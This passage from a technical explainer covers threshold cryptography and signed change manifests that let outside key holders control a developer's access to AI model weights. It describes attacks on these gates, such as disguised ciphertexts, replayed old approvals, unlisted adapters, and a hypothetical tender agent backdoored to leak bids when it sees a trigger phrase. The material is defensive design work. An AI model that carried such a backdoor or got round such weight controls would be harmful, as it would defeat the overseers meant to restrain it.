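Shamir saw that a dealer could prevent this by drawing a new curve with the same height at zero and issuing new shares, but a key from distributed generation has no dealer. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how the holders can renew the shares themselves. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose height at zero is 0 and deals out shares of it. All the holders add the shares they receive to their old ones, then erase the old ones. The key stays the same because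 the new polynomials add zero to it.

If the five polynomials add up to 11x + 50x², the holders add 61, 28, 95, 68 and 44 to their shares, and the new shares are 28, 31, 51, 88 and 45. Holders 1, 3 and 5 can still recover the key, because 14 × 28 + 23 × 51 + 61 × 45 = 4,310, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. The thief who stole 64 and 53 before the renewal and 45 after it calculates 78 + 61 × 45 and gets a remainder of 10 instead of 42. Herzberg and colleagues point out that, for a secret that lasts five years, weekly renewal cuts the time available for stealing enough shares from five years to one week.

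A dishonest holder could ruin the key during a renewal by dealing a polynomial whose height at zero is not 0. If the height were 1, the shares would then combine to 43 instead of 42, and nobody could open the weights. Feldman's check catches this if the holders leave out C₀, because any polynomial whose height at zero is not 0 will then fail. A holder who finds a bad piece accuses the sender, who can respond by revealing the piece and proving that it matches the encrypted message they sent. Everyone can then see who lied. A closely related procedure lets the honest holders restore a lost share without learning it.

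The method works only if an attacker controls fewer than half the holders in any one period. A holder whose machine is compromised during a renewal counts as compromised in the periods before and after it. The holders also have to remove intruders from their machines and replace the keys that protect their messages to each other. Otherwise, an intruder who had copied those keys could read the next set of pieces and use them to update a stolen share.

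Renewing the shares doesn't help once a thief has three from the same period, because three are enough to recover the key. The holders would then have to create a new wrapping key, but that wouldn't protect any copy of the encrypted weights the thief already has.

### Replacing a key holder

Key holders also change. If the laboratory closed, the others could leave it out of the next renewal. Its old share would then stop working with theirs, and the 3-of-5 gate would become a 3-of-4 gate. The holders need resharing to bring in a replacement or to change how many must agree. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an organisation like the United Nations that decides by simple majority. As its membership grows, the number of shares needed has to grow too.

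Their method never rebuilds the key. Suppose that holders 1, 3 and 5 carry out the handover:

1. Each of them treats its own share as a secret and divides it among the new holders, with a polynomial suited to the new threshold. For a 4-of-7 gate, that would be a polynomial of degree 3 with seven pieces.
2. Each new holder receives three pieces, one from each old holder. It multiplies them by the familiar weights 14, 23 and 61 and adds the results. The total is its new share.
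3. The old holders erase their shares and the pieces.

The weights that combine the three old shares into the key also combine the three new curves into a single curve whose height at zero is 42. The old holders gain no power from the procedure, since any three of them could already rebuild the key.

In this basic form, an old holder could sabotage the handover by dividing a number other than its real share. The numbers published for Feldman's check can make this detectable. When the laboratory checked its share of 20, it got 365, and anyone can calculate the same 365 from the published numbers without knowing the share. If the laboratory later took part in a handover, the number C₀ for its new polynomial would also have to be 365.

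Desmedt and Jajodia also adapt resharing to keys for RSA, an older public-key method. Holders of RSA key shares must not know the modulus for the arithmetic, because it would reveal the key. They work with ordinary whole numbers instead, which makes the shares longer at every handover. Keys based on discrete logarithms do not have this problem.

The third step, erasing the old shares, is the hardest to enforce because no calculation can prove that someone has kept no copy. Resharing leaves the key unchanged, so any three of the original shares still combine to 42. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only once even the executive cannot access it. Desmedt and Jajodia calculate how many old holders must erase their shares. In a 3-of-5 gate, erasing three is enough, because the remaining two cannot recover the key. But if the developer secretly keeps its two, all three outsiders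 must erase theirs. A single forgotten backup at the auditing firm would let the developer open the weights with that firm's old share.

The developer and the new holders could wrap the data key again under a new wrapping key, which takes almost no work. But anyone who had saved the old wrapped data key could still unwrap it with three old shares. To shut the old holders out completely, the developer would have to encrypt all 2 terabytes under a new data key and delete every copy of the old encrypted file.

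## Decrypting and signing without reassembling the key

Holders 1, 3 and 5 rebuilt the tender agent's wrapping key by handing their shares to a machine, which combined them and then had the key, 42, in its memory. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and will never need the holders again. The copy opens every version of the model that the developer has locked, or later locks, with the matching public key, even if the holders renew their shares.

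The machine that rebuilds a divided decryption key would probably belong to the developer, which needs somewhere to run the weights. The developer could then keep the key after its first use and no longer need the holders' approval. Similarly, anyone who rebuilds a divided signing key once can sign any approval they like. To avoid this, each holder can compute part of the decryption or signature with its own share and send only the result.

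### Unwrapping the data key

ElGamal encryption, a public-key method from the 1980s, is easy to divide in this way. The private key is a number s, and the public key is Y = g^s. To encrypt a data key m, a machine draws a random number r and computes a pair:

(g^r, m·Y^r)

The second number is the data key multiplied by a mask, Y^r. The owner of s can compute the mask from the first number, because (g^r)^s = g^(rs) = Y^r. No publicly known method lets anyone else find the mask faster than by solving the discrete logarithm problem.

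In the example, g is 16, the arithmetic is modulo 389, and the public key is 25. Suppose the data key for the agent's current weights is 30 and the machine draws r = 10. Then g^r is 216, the mask 25^r is 164, and the masked key, 30 × 164, is 252. The machine stores (216, 252) beside the encrypted weights and erases the data key and r.

Later the developer needs to repair the agent, and the laboratory agrees to help. Their shares are 64, 53 and 20, for holders 1, 3 and 4. The Lagrange coefficients for this group are 2, −2 and 1, and 2 × 64 − 2 × 53 + 20 is indeed 42, but nobody does that sum. Each holder raises 216 to the power of its own share instead:

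- Holder 1: 216⁶⁴ = 335
- Holder 3: 216⁵³ = 93
- Holder 4: 216²⁰ = 35

The machine that will receive the data key combines these partial results, with the coefficients as exponents. It computes 335² × 93⁻² × 35, where the negative power means division, and gets 164, which is the mask. Dividing 252 by 164 modulo 389 gives the data key, 30. This works because exponents add up when numbers are multiplied:

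∏ ((g^r)^(s_i))^(λ_i) = (g^r)^(Σ λ_i·s_i) = (g^r)^s = Y^r

The machine now has the data key and the mask, but not 42 or anyone's share. The next version of the weights will use a new data key and a new r, so these partial results will not decrypt it. The holders can encrypt their partial results to the receiving machine so that they never see the data key themselves. The machine can still decrypt this version for as long as it keeps the number 30, so the gate also needs protected hardware.

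*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a working open-source library that encrypts data under a symmetric key and encrypts that key with threshold ElGamal. A gate could use the same method for 2 terabytes of weights and their data key, though nobody has announced doing so for a frontier model.

### Proving that a partial result is correct

If the laboratory sent 36 instead of 35, the machine would compute a useless data key and could not tell which holder was at fault. Each holder therefore attaches a proof. From the numbers that the dealers published for Feldman's check, anyone can calculate that g raised to the laboratory's share is 365. The laboratory has to show that the exponent that turns 16 into 365 also turns 216 into 35, without revealing that it is 20:

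1. It draws a random number w, say 9, and computes 16⁹ = 208 and 216⁹ = 91.
2. It hashes all the numbers involved to get a challenge c. Suppose that c is 5.
3. It computes z = w + c × 20 = 109, which leaves 12 modulo 97, and sends 208, 91 and 12.
4. The machine recomputes the challenge and checks two equations. The first is 16¹² = 208 × 365⁵, and both sides are 58. The second is 216¹² = 91 × 35⁵, and both sides are 113.

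A wrong partial result could pass the check for only one of the 97 possible challenges, and the laboratory must choose 208 and 91 before it learns the challenge. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of getting away with cheating is negligible. The response 12 does not reveal the share, because every possible share could have produced it with some value of w. But the laboratory must never use the same w twice, since subtracting one response from the other would cancel w and expose the share.

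The party that asks for the decryption can also attack the scheme. Suppose the holders refuse to unlock the tender agent but will unlock an old test model. The developer multiplies the first number of the stored pair by 16 and the second by 25 × 16, which turns (216, 252) into (344, 49). The holders don't recognize either number, so the developer presents the pair as the test model's wrapped key. The holders decrypt it to 91. The developer divides by 16 and gets 30, the tender agent's data key.

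The version of ElGamal in Thetacrypt, which Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro designed, prevents this trick. Whoever encrypts must attach a proof that they know r, and the proof can also cover a label such as the model's name and version. A developer that has erased r cannot produce a proof for the disguised pair. (A developer that has kept r can compute the mask and needs no holders at all, so the machine that does the wrapping needs as much scrutiny as the one that unwraps.)

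### Signing with FROST

The holders also have to approve changes, and a server must be able to check their approval before it loads new weights. A threshold signature gives the server one ordinary-looking signature to check. The holders should generate a separate divided key for signing, but the arithmetic below reuses the same numbers.

FROST divides the work of producing a Schnorr signature among several parties. Schnorr signatures are closely related to the proof above. A single signer with private key s picks a secret one-time number, or nonce, and publishes R = g^nonce. The signer hashes R, the public key Y and the message into a challenge c, and computes z = nonce + c·s. The signature is (R, z), and anyone can check that g^z = R·Y^c.

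*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how k holders can make such a signature together. The document, RFC 9591, comes from the research branch of the body that publishes internet standards, and is informational rather than a standard.

In round one, each participating holder draws two secret nonces, d_i and e_i, and sends g^(d_i) and g^(e_i) to a coordinator. The coordinator can be anyone, including the developer, because it never handles a share.

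In round two, the coordinator sends every holder the message and the full list of published numbers. Each holder hashes these, together with its own number and the public key, into a binding factor ρ_i. The holders can all calculate the same R, by multiplying together g^(d_i) × (g^(e_i))^(ρ_i) for everyone taking part, and they hash it into the same challenge c. Then each holder sends back

z_i = d_i + e_i·ρ_i + λ_i·s_i·c

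where λ_i is its Lagrange coefficient and s_i its share. With made-up hash values and c = 11, the developer and the laboratory might produce these numbers, all modulo 97 from the sixth column on:

| Holder | d | e | ρ | λ | Nonce part, d + e·ρ | Key part, λ·s·c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 | 8 | −2 | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| 4 | 18 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 70 | 26 | 96 |
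| **Total** | | | | | **3** | **74** | **77** |

The key parts add up to 74, which is 11 × 42 modulo 97, although nobody has computed the private key, 42. R is 16³ = 206, so the signature is (206, 77). To verify it, the server computes 16⁷⁷ and 206 × 25¹¹ and finds that both equal 81. This is the same check it would run for a single signer, and nothing in the signature shows that there were several.

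The second nonce prevents an attack on simpler designs. If each holder used only one nonce, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once, choose its own numbers after seeing everyone else's, and combine the responses into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. The binding factor makes each response useless outside its own session. The nonces must also be fresh every time. Three responses made with the same pair would give an observer three equations in three unknowns, one of which is the holder's share. A holder could accidentally reuse nonces after restoring a signing machine from backup.

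One uncooperative holder can stop a FROST signature by sending a wrong response or none. The coordinator can detect a wrong response by checking it against the holder's public numbers. In the laboratory's case, 16⁹⁶ should equal 85 × 327² × 365¹¹, and both reduce to 73. If the check fails or no response arrives, the coordinator starts again with another holder. The delay might be a serious nuisance for a transaction system, but a system that controls changes to model weights can tolerate it.

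### Signing with BLS in one round

BLS signatures, which Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham devised, need no nonces. The signer hashes the message to a point h on a suitable elliptic curve, and the signature is simply h^s. To divide it, each holder sends σ_i = h^(s_i), and anyone can combine k of these pieces:

σ = ∏ σ_i^(λ_i) = h^s

The calculation is the same as in threshold decryption. If the message hashed to 216, the pieces would be 335, 93 and 35 again, and the signature would be 164. The holders don't need to know in advance who else will sign, and they can send their pieces on different days.

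The check relies on a pairing, a function e that lets an exponent move from one input to the other. The verifier tests whether e(σ, g) = e(h, Y), which holds because e(h^s, g) = e(h, g^s). The same test works on a single piece, with the holder's own public number in place of Y. Pairings exist only on special curves, and the toy numbers modulo 389 have no useful pairing. Silence Laboratories, a threshold cryptography vendor, calls threshold signing with BLS almost trivial and ranks Schnorr as the next easiest.

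### One signature or a list of signatures

The holders could instead each sign the approval with their own ordinary key. The verifier would keep a list of the five public keys and accept an approval with at least three valid signatures. The sizes below assume the common Ed25519 curve for FROST and the multisignature, and BLS12-381 for BLS.

| | FROST | BLS | 3-of-5 multisignature |
|---|---|---|---|
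| Size of an approval | 64 bytes | 48 bytes | 192 bytes |
| Verifier stores | one key, 32 bytes | one key, 96 bytes | five keys, 160 bytes, and the number 3 |
| Approval shows who signed | no | no | yes |
| Verifier's work when a holder is replaced | none | none | update the list |

Saving 128 bytes on an approval for a 2-terabyte file is pointless, and a threshold signature does not show who signed. A BLS signature is identical whichever three holders made it. If the tender agent starts leaking bids, the building firm will want to know which outsider approved the change.

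The holders could save the individual pieces as a record, but a piece doesn't prove that its holder took part. If the developer and the laboratory pooled 64, 53 and 20, they could work out the whole curve and with it the trustee's share. They could then produce the trustee's piece and blame the trustee. A convincing record needs a separate signature from each holder, and those signatures together would already be a multisignature.

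A verifier with a single public key also cannot tell whether anyone divided the private key, because a developer that generated the key alone would produce the same kind of signature. With a list of public keys, the firm can at least ask the university whether the fourth key is its own.

Multisignatures therefore look like the better choice for most approvals of weight changes. Threshold signatures have one strong advantage when the verifier is hard to update, such as a chip with a public key fixed in its circuits. Resharing can replace every holder without changing that key, whereas a fixed list of five names would go out of date. The choice between the two exists only for signing, because a list of signatures cannot decrypt a file unless some machine already has the key.

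### Speed

Barbaraci and colleagues ran their library on small rented servers, with seven nodes, any four of which could act together. They first placed all the nodes in one data centre, then spread them over Frankfurt, Sydney, Toronto and San Francisco, which raised average network delays from about 0.65 milliseconds to roughly 43 and 100 milliseconds. FROST needs two rounds of messages, so each signature would probably take a few tenths of a second on a lightly loaded global network.

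Capacity depended mostly on the mathematics behind each scheme. With seven nodes, threshold ElGamal and FROST ran efficiently up to about 64 requests per second, BLS up to 32, and a threshold version of RSA up to 8. The distance between nodes barely affected these figures, but adding nodes reduced capacity. With 127 nodes, FROST handled one request per second and ElGamal two.

A tender agent that received new weights every week would need 52 approvals a year, and the seven-node network could produce all of them in less than a second. Servers load weights more often than that. If 10,000 servers each needed a threshold decryption at start-up, the network would take about two and a half minutes, assuming the holders' computers answered automatically. When people have to read and consider a request, almost all of the delay comes from their review.

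### The December 2026 statement

Threshold ElGamal, FROST and BLS all fail if someone can solve the discrete logarithm problem, because they could then compute the private key from the public key. Until recently the main worry was a future quantum computer, but the joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December 2026 gives a more immediate reason for concern. The weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so no software patch can remove them. The companies told the US government, are withholding their methods, and said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

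The statement named no algorithms and excluded only the newer US post-quantum standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns discrete logarithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing. He advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. That would include the usual forms of all three schemes.

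For a gate, protecting encrypted files is more urgent than protecting signatures. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A thief could copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key today and decrypt them once the wrapping encryption can be broken, even if the holders have replaced the wrapping key by then. Model weights lose value as better models appear, so they may need only a few years of secrecy. A forged signature is useful only while some verifier still accepts the old key, and the holders can prevent forgery by replacing the key in time, except on chips with fixed keys.

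The statement also raises a problem for the gate's main purpose, because the companies that know of undisclosed weaknesses are frontier developers, which the gate is supposed to restrain. A developer with a private method for computing discrete logarithms could work out the wrapping key from its public half and override its agent without asking any holder. Nothing indicates that either company has such a method or would use it this way, but a client could not rule it out.

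Shamir's scheme would remain secure, because two shares reveal no information about the key, but the public key and the encrypted messages that carry the shares lack this protection.

### Why the new signature standard is hard to divide

The main post-quantum signature standard in the US is ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much like in Schnorr, the signer multiplies the secret s by a challenge c, adds a random y, and publishes z = y + c·s. But in ML-DSA the secret numbers and z must all be small, which lets z leak information about s.

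Suppose c·s is between −3 and 3, and y is a random whole number from −10 to 10. If z is 13, then c·s must be 3. To prevent such leaks, the signer throws away any z outside −7 to 7 and starts again. Inside that range, each z is equally likely whatever the secret is. ML-DSA applies this kind of test to each of many numbers in the signature, plus a test that involves a second secret, so a signer often needs several attempts.

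A single signer can retry with almost no extra work, but dividing the key creates two problems. First, Shamir shares and Lagrange coefficients are large, random-looking numbers even when the secret is small. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes an older remedy that covers them with a lot of random noise, but the signatures then grow to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and standard software rejects them. Second, no holder has the second secret, so the holders must run its test jointly on their shares. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, identify this joint test as the reason earlier schemes need so many rounds of messages.

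Four recent schemes produce signatures that ordinary ML-DSA software accepts:

| Scheme | Number of holders | Rounds when signing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilithium (2025) | 2 | 14 per attempt | only two signers |
| Mithril (2026) | up to 6 | 3 per attempt | messages of up to 1 MB per holder |
| Quorus (2026) | any | 16 to 29 | most holders must be honest |
| TALUS (2026) | any | 1 with trusted hardware, 2 without | about 16,000 signatures per key |

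In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues present Mithril, which avoids large numbers by cutting the key into small pieces instead of using Shamir's curve. This works much like Shamir's padlocks. A 3-of-5 gate needs ten pieces, each holder has six of them, and the number of pieces grows rapidly as holders join. Celi and colleagues measured less than a second per attempt, even between distant sites. If half the attempts succeed, as in their communication estimates, a signature takes two attempts on average.

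*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) instead has the holders do the whole signing calculation jointly on shares. Its 16 to 29 rounds would take about two or three seconds at 100 milliseconds each, which is fast enough for approving weights.

Kao and Chang save rounds by choosing random numbers in advance for which the difficult test cannot fail. About 32 percent qualify, so the holders try roughly three to find a good one. The shortcut leaks a little information with every signature, so they require a new key after about 2¹⁴ signatures, which would take 315 years at one a week. Their two-round version needs n ≥ 2k − 1, which a 3-of-5 gate just satisfies but a 4-of-5 gate does not. They timed the arithmetic at a few milliseconds but did not measure network delays, and part of the security analysis relies on a model instead of a proof.

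*Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a commercial threshold ML-DSA product from Silence Laboratories, with an extension that ties the identity of the signing group to a standard signature. If independent cryptographers confirm that the extension works, it could remove one of the main objections to using threshold signatures for weight approvals, which is that they don't name the signers.

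None of these schemes is a standard. NIST (2026) issued its first formal call for threshold schemes in January and lists 60 preview submissions in three batches. Teams presented the last batch in September and October. The submissions include FROST, threshold BLS, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. Three others, Amber, Adamas and THQC, offer post-quantum threshold decryption, which a gate needs more urgently. Teams must next submit full specifications with open-source code, but NIST has not set deadlines. After public analysis, NIST plans to publish a report that may include recommendations, so an official standard is probably years away.

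### Keys that have to last for years

A developer who wants a post-quantum gate now can build much of one with ordinary tools. For approvals, each holder can sign separately with standard ML-DSA. At the highest security level, three signatures take up about 14 kilobytes and the verifier's five public keys about 13 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the weights.

For decryption, the developer could split each data key directly with Shamir's scheme instead of using a long-lived wrapping key. It would send each holder a share encrypted with ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for transporting keys. To unlock a version, three holders would send their shares to the receiving machine, which would rebuild the data key. This reassembles a key, but that key opens only one version, and the machine needs it anyway.

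This approach is simpler but takes more upkeep, because every new version needs five new shares and replacing a holder means redoing the shares for every stored version. Feldman's and Pedersen's checks rely on discrete logarithms, so the holders would also need another way to catch a developer that deals out worthless shares.

The new standards may not last forever either. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks the type of lattice that ML-DSA and ML-KEM rely on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is hopelessly impractical. The group expects the attack to improve, but whether it will ever threaten real systems is an open question. Ryan (2026), in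 *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change is more likely to cause a security failure than the attack is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the symmetric cipher that protects the weights, but the attack does not affect the full cipher.

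CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A gate could combine schemes by making the data key from two random halves, both required. The developer would wrap one half with threshold ElGamal, split the other into Shamir shares, and send those shares encrypted using ML-KEM. An attacker would then have to break both the discrete-logarithm and the lattice-based encryption.

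It should also be possible to replace either scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability, more than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. For a gate, a replacement requires at least three holders to unlock every stored data key once so that the developer can wrap it again. The developer and the holders should agree on that procedure at the start, because the developer could not replace the old scheme if fewer than three holders were still operating and willing to cooperate.

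## Tying an approval to one exact change

Three valid signatures prove that three key holders signed the same string of bytes. If that string is "tender agent update approved", the developer can attach the signatures to any weights, including a version that leaks bids.

The holders can prevent this by signing a change manifest, a document that states exactly which change to which weights they approve. Software distributors already sign similar documents. Using a manifest to restrain a frontier developer is still a proposal, and there is no agreed format for one.

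### The fields of a manifest

Suppose that the tender agent still misreads prices in foreign currencies. Version 7 is in service, and the holders are willing to allow one round of fine-tuning. Their manifest might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | weight change, format 1 | The developer reuses a signature that a holder gave for another purpose |
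| Starting weights | hash of version 7 | The developer applies the repair to a different model that already leaks |
| Action | fine-tune once, no export | Permission to train becomes permission to copy the weights or deploy them |
| Training data | hash of 400 corrected tenders | The developer adds examples that teach leaking |
| Training code | hash of the program and its software libraries | The program ignores the data or includes a hidden step |
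| Settings | three passes, learning rate, random seed | The developer trains many times and keeps the run that suits it |
| Limits on the result | small changes to 20 listed matrices | The developer rewrites the whole model |
| Destination | public key of one protected machine | The decrypted weights arrive on an unguarded computer |
| Expiry | 12 March 2027, 12:00 UTC | The developer saves the approval for a convenient moment |
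| Serial number | 8 | The developer uses the approval twice |

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether its contents are safe. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes using a signed hash to detect data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with a set of training examples. The hash in the manifest can detect tampering in the same way, but it can't detect harmful examples that the developer wrote itself, so at least one outsider has to read the 400 tenders before signing.

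Some systems omit the document type. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, describes an Ethereum signing method that accepts arbitrary bytes, with no prefix indicating their purpose.

All the holders must also sign identical bytes, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes signed records for a related purpose, restarting halted AI agents. A standard rule determines the exact bytes of each record, and a unique identifier prevents its reuse. When two signatures were required, Fernandez's software rejected all 2,000 test attempts by an attacker with only one key.

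### Approving the recipe and approving the result

This manifest approves a recipe, so it can't include the hash of the new weights, which nobody knows until training ends. After training, the holders need to sign a second manifest, the result manifest, which contains the hash of the new weights, the hash of the recipe manifest, the test results and the servers that may run the new version. The recipe manifest lets the holders release version 7 for training, and the result manifest lets servers load version 8.

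If the holders approved only recipes, a server could not identify the resulting weights. Harmless examples can also have side effects. The agent might learn its currencies but become more likely to reveal secret prices, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the 400 tenders.

If they approved only the trained weights, they would have to rely on tests. Somebody could train the agent to reveal prices only when a rival's email contains a particular phrase. This hidden behaviour, or backdoor, could pass thousands of tests because no tester would think of the phrase. It would be easier to spot in the training examples. The developer would also have had access to the decrypted weights for training before anyone outside had agreed.

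### Old approvals and old versions

Suppose version 6 sometimes revealed a price to a rival who kept asking, and version 7 fixed this. The developer still has the result manifest for version 6, with three genuine signatures. If the developer presents that manifest again, the signatures and hash will be correct, and a server that keeps no record of later versions will load version 6.

The serial number prevents this. Each server keeps the last number it accepted, 7, in storage that the developer can't reset, and rejects anything lower. Expiry gives weaker protection because whoever controls the server's clock can turn it back. If version 8 turns out badly, the holders can restore version 7 by signing manifest number 9 with version 7's hash.

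The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, covers these attacks in detail. It requires each new list of trusted keys to have a number exactly one higher than the last. This rule is sensible for manifests too, because if servers accepted any higher number, an attacker who got one manifest through with the number 1,000,000 would make every later repair look out of date.

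A developer could also leave the leaky version running by never installing the new one. The specification treats this as a freeze attack. Its remedy is a short-lived statement of the latest version, which an automated process signs repeatedly. A computer that receives only an expired statement stops the update and reports a problem. The tender agent's holders could sign such a statement every week, and servers could refuse to start the agent without a current one, but the agent would become unavailable if the holders stopped signing.

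### What the loader checks

The loader is the program that puts weights into a server's memory. Before it accepts version 8, it would go through these steps:

1. It reads the result manifest according to one strict format and rejects it if any field is missing or unknown.
2. It counts the valid signatures over those exact bytes. The Update Framework counts each key only once, so nobody can reach a threshold of three by signing three times.
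3. It checks that the serial number is one higher than the last and that the recipe started from version 7.
4. It checks the expiry date and confirms that its own server is on the list of destinations.
5. It copies the weights into protected memory, hashes that copy and compares the hash with the manifest. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again, the developer could swap the file in between.
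6. It records the new serial number and starts the model.

At two gigabytes per second, hashing 2 terabytes takes about 17 minutes. The developer can shorten this by splitting the file into pieces and putting a hash of the list of piece hashes in the manifest, so that many processors can check pieces at the same time.

Software for comparing a model with a signed list of hashes already exists, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for it in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature covers a list of file hashes, which can include those of the weights, the configuration files, the training data and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Listing them together prevents somebody from combining new weights with an old configuration.

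Model signing normally relies on the publisher's signature. That isn't enough for the gate, because the publisher is the party that the holders want to restrain. The introduction to the format also mentions no expiry date and no protection against a return to an old version. Maruseac and colleagues plan to include extra signed information, such as the sources of the training data and the model version. They are developing this with CoSAI, the industry coalition that published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A gate could probably use their format for the list of files and add its own fields.

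### What the Bybit signers saw

Holders can still approve the wrong change if the manifest they sign differs from the one on their screens. In February 2025, this kind of deception cost the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit more than $1.4 billion. Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet made by a company called Safe. Transactions needed approval from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

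The thieves broke into the computer of a Safe developer and altered the web page on which customers approve transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered page did:

1. It behaved normally until one of Bybit's authorised signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted wallet.
2. It saved a copy of the intended transfer and replaced it with a different operation.
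3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own signing device for approval.
4. It put the original transfer back on display and attached the new signature to it, so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The replacement operation swapped the program that controlled the wallet for one that belonged to the thieves. All the signatures on the operation were genuine. Bybit's rule required three people to agree, but all three relied on the same web page, so the thieves only had to corrupt that page.

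The signing devices did receive the replacement transaction. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved it without checking the full details there. They might not have noticed anything if they had, because the transaction data was mostly unreadable code. The most important difference was an operation type of 1 instead of 0, and even that might not have looked suspicious, since Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of type 1 in January.

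Weights are harder to inspect than payments. Nobody can read 2 terabytes of numbers, and a hash on a screen is 64 meaningless characters. An approver could compare the hash on the developer's web page with the one on the signing device, as *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) recommends for payments. This would reveal a substituted hash, but not one that was already wrong when the developer put it on the page.

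Each holder therefore needs its own software to decode the exact bytes the holder is about to sign and display them in plain words. The software should calculate the hashes from the holder's own copies of the training data and code, and highlight every difference from the previous manifest. Ideally, the holders would get this software from different suppliers. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for withdrawals, in which independent signers work out for themselves what the bytes would do. The paper compares this arrangement with a European payment rule under which an approval code becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes.

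Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet that allows only the operations Bybit needed, and an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies. A manifest format should likewise offer a short list of actions, none of which lets the developer run arbitrary programs on the weights.

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a larger theft that exposed a different weakness. In October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, whose own systems signed every transaction. One kind of Ethereum authorisation works only if it contains the wallet's next transaction number, which is much like a manifest's serial number. The attackers couldn't predict that number, so they had Binance's system sign fifty authorisations with consecutive numbers. One matched and gave the attackers' program control of the wallet until somebody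 cancelled the authorisation. Even replacing the keys would not have ended that control. Key holders should therefore refuse to sign manifests for several future serial numbers at once, and a person should review each manifest.

### Adapters and compressed versions

A developer can change a model without touching its main file. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the loader adds to the original ones. In the common method, LoRA, the change to each matrix of weights is the product of two thin matrices:

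W* = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, or one for every 512 in W₀. At the same ratio, an adapter for the whole 2-terabyte model would take up about 4 gigabytes.

If the loader checks only the main file, the hash of version 7 will still be correct while an adapter teaches the agent to leak bids. The manifest has to list every file that contributes weights, and the loader has to refuse any others. It should also name the base model for each adapter, since an adapter that the holders tested with version 7 may behave differently on version 6. (Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour with no change to any weights.)

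Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which makes it cheaper to run. Rounding changes most of the numbers and gives the file a new hash, so the original approval no longer matches it. The developer may then ask for an exception, arguing that it is "the same model". The holders should refuse, because rounding can affect behaviour, and a dishonest developer could prepare weights that behave well until somebody compresses them. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so a holder with access to the approved weights can run the compression program and compare hashes. The holders can also run their tests on the compressed version that clients will use.

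### Did the result follow the recipe?

The result manifest for version 8 names a recipe, but the developer might have trained on something else. A holder with a suitable machine could check this by repeating the training from version 7 and comparing hashes. This is practical because fine-tuning on 400 examples takes little time.

The hashes will often differ even if everyone is honest, because computers round their sums. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each 0.4 is lost in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among many processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run. The resulting tiny differences grow as training continues.

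The recipe can specify the order of the sums, along with the random seed, the chip model and the software versions. This usually makes training slower, and each holder needs the same kind of chips. Without such rules, the holders have to decide how much mismatch to accept, and a dishonest developer can hide a change within that margin.

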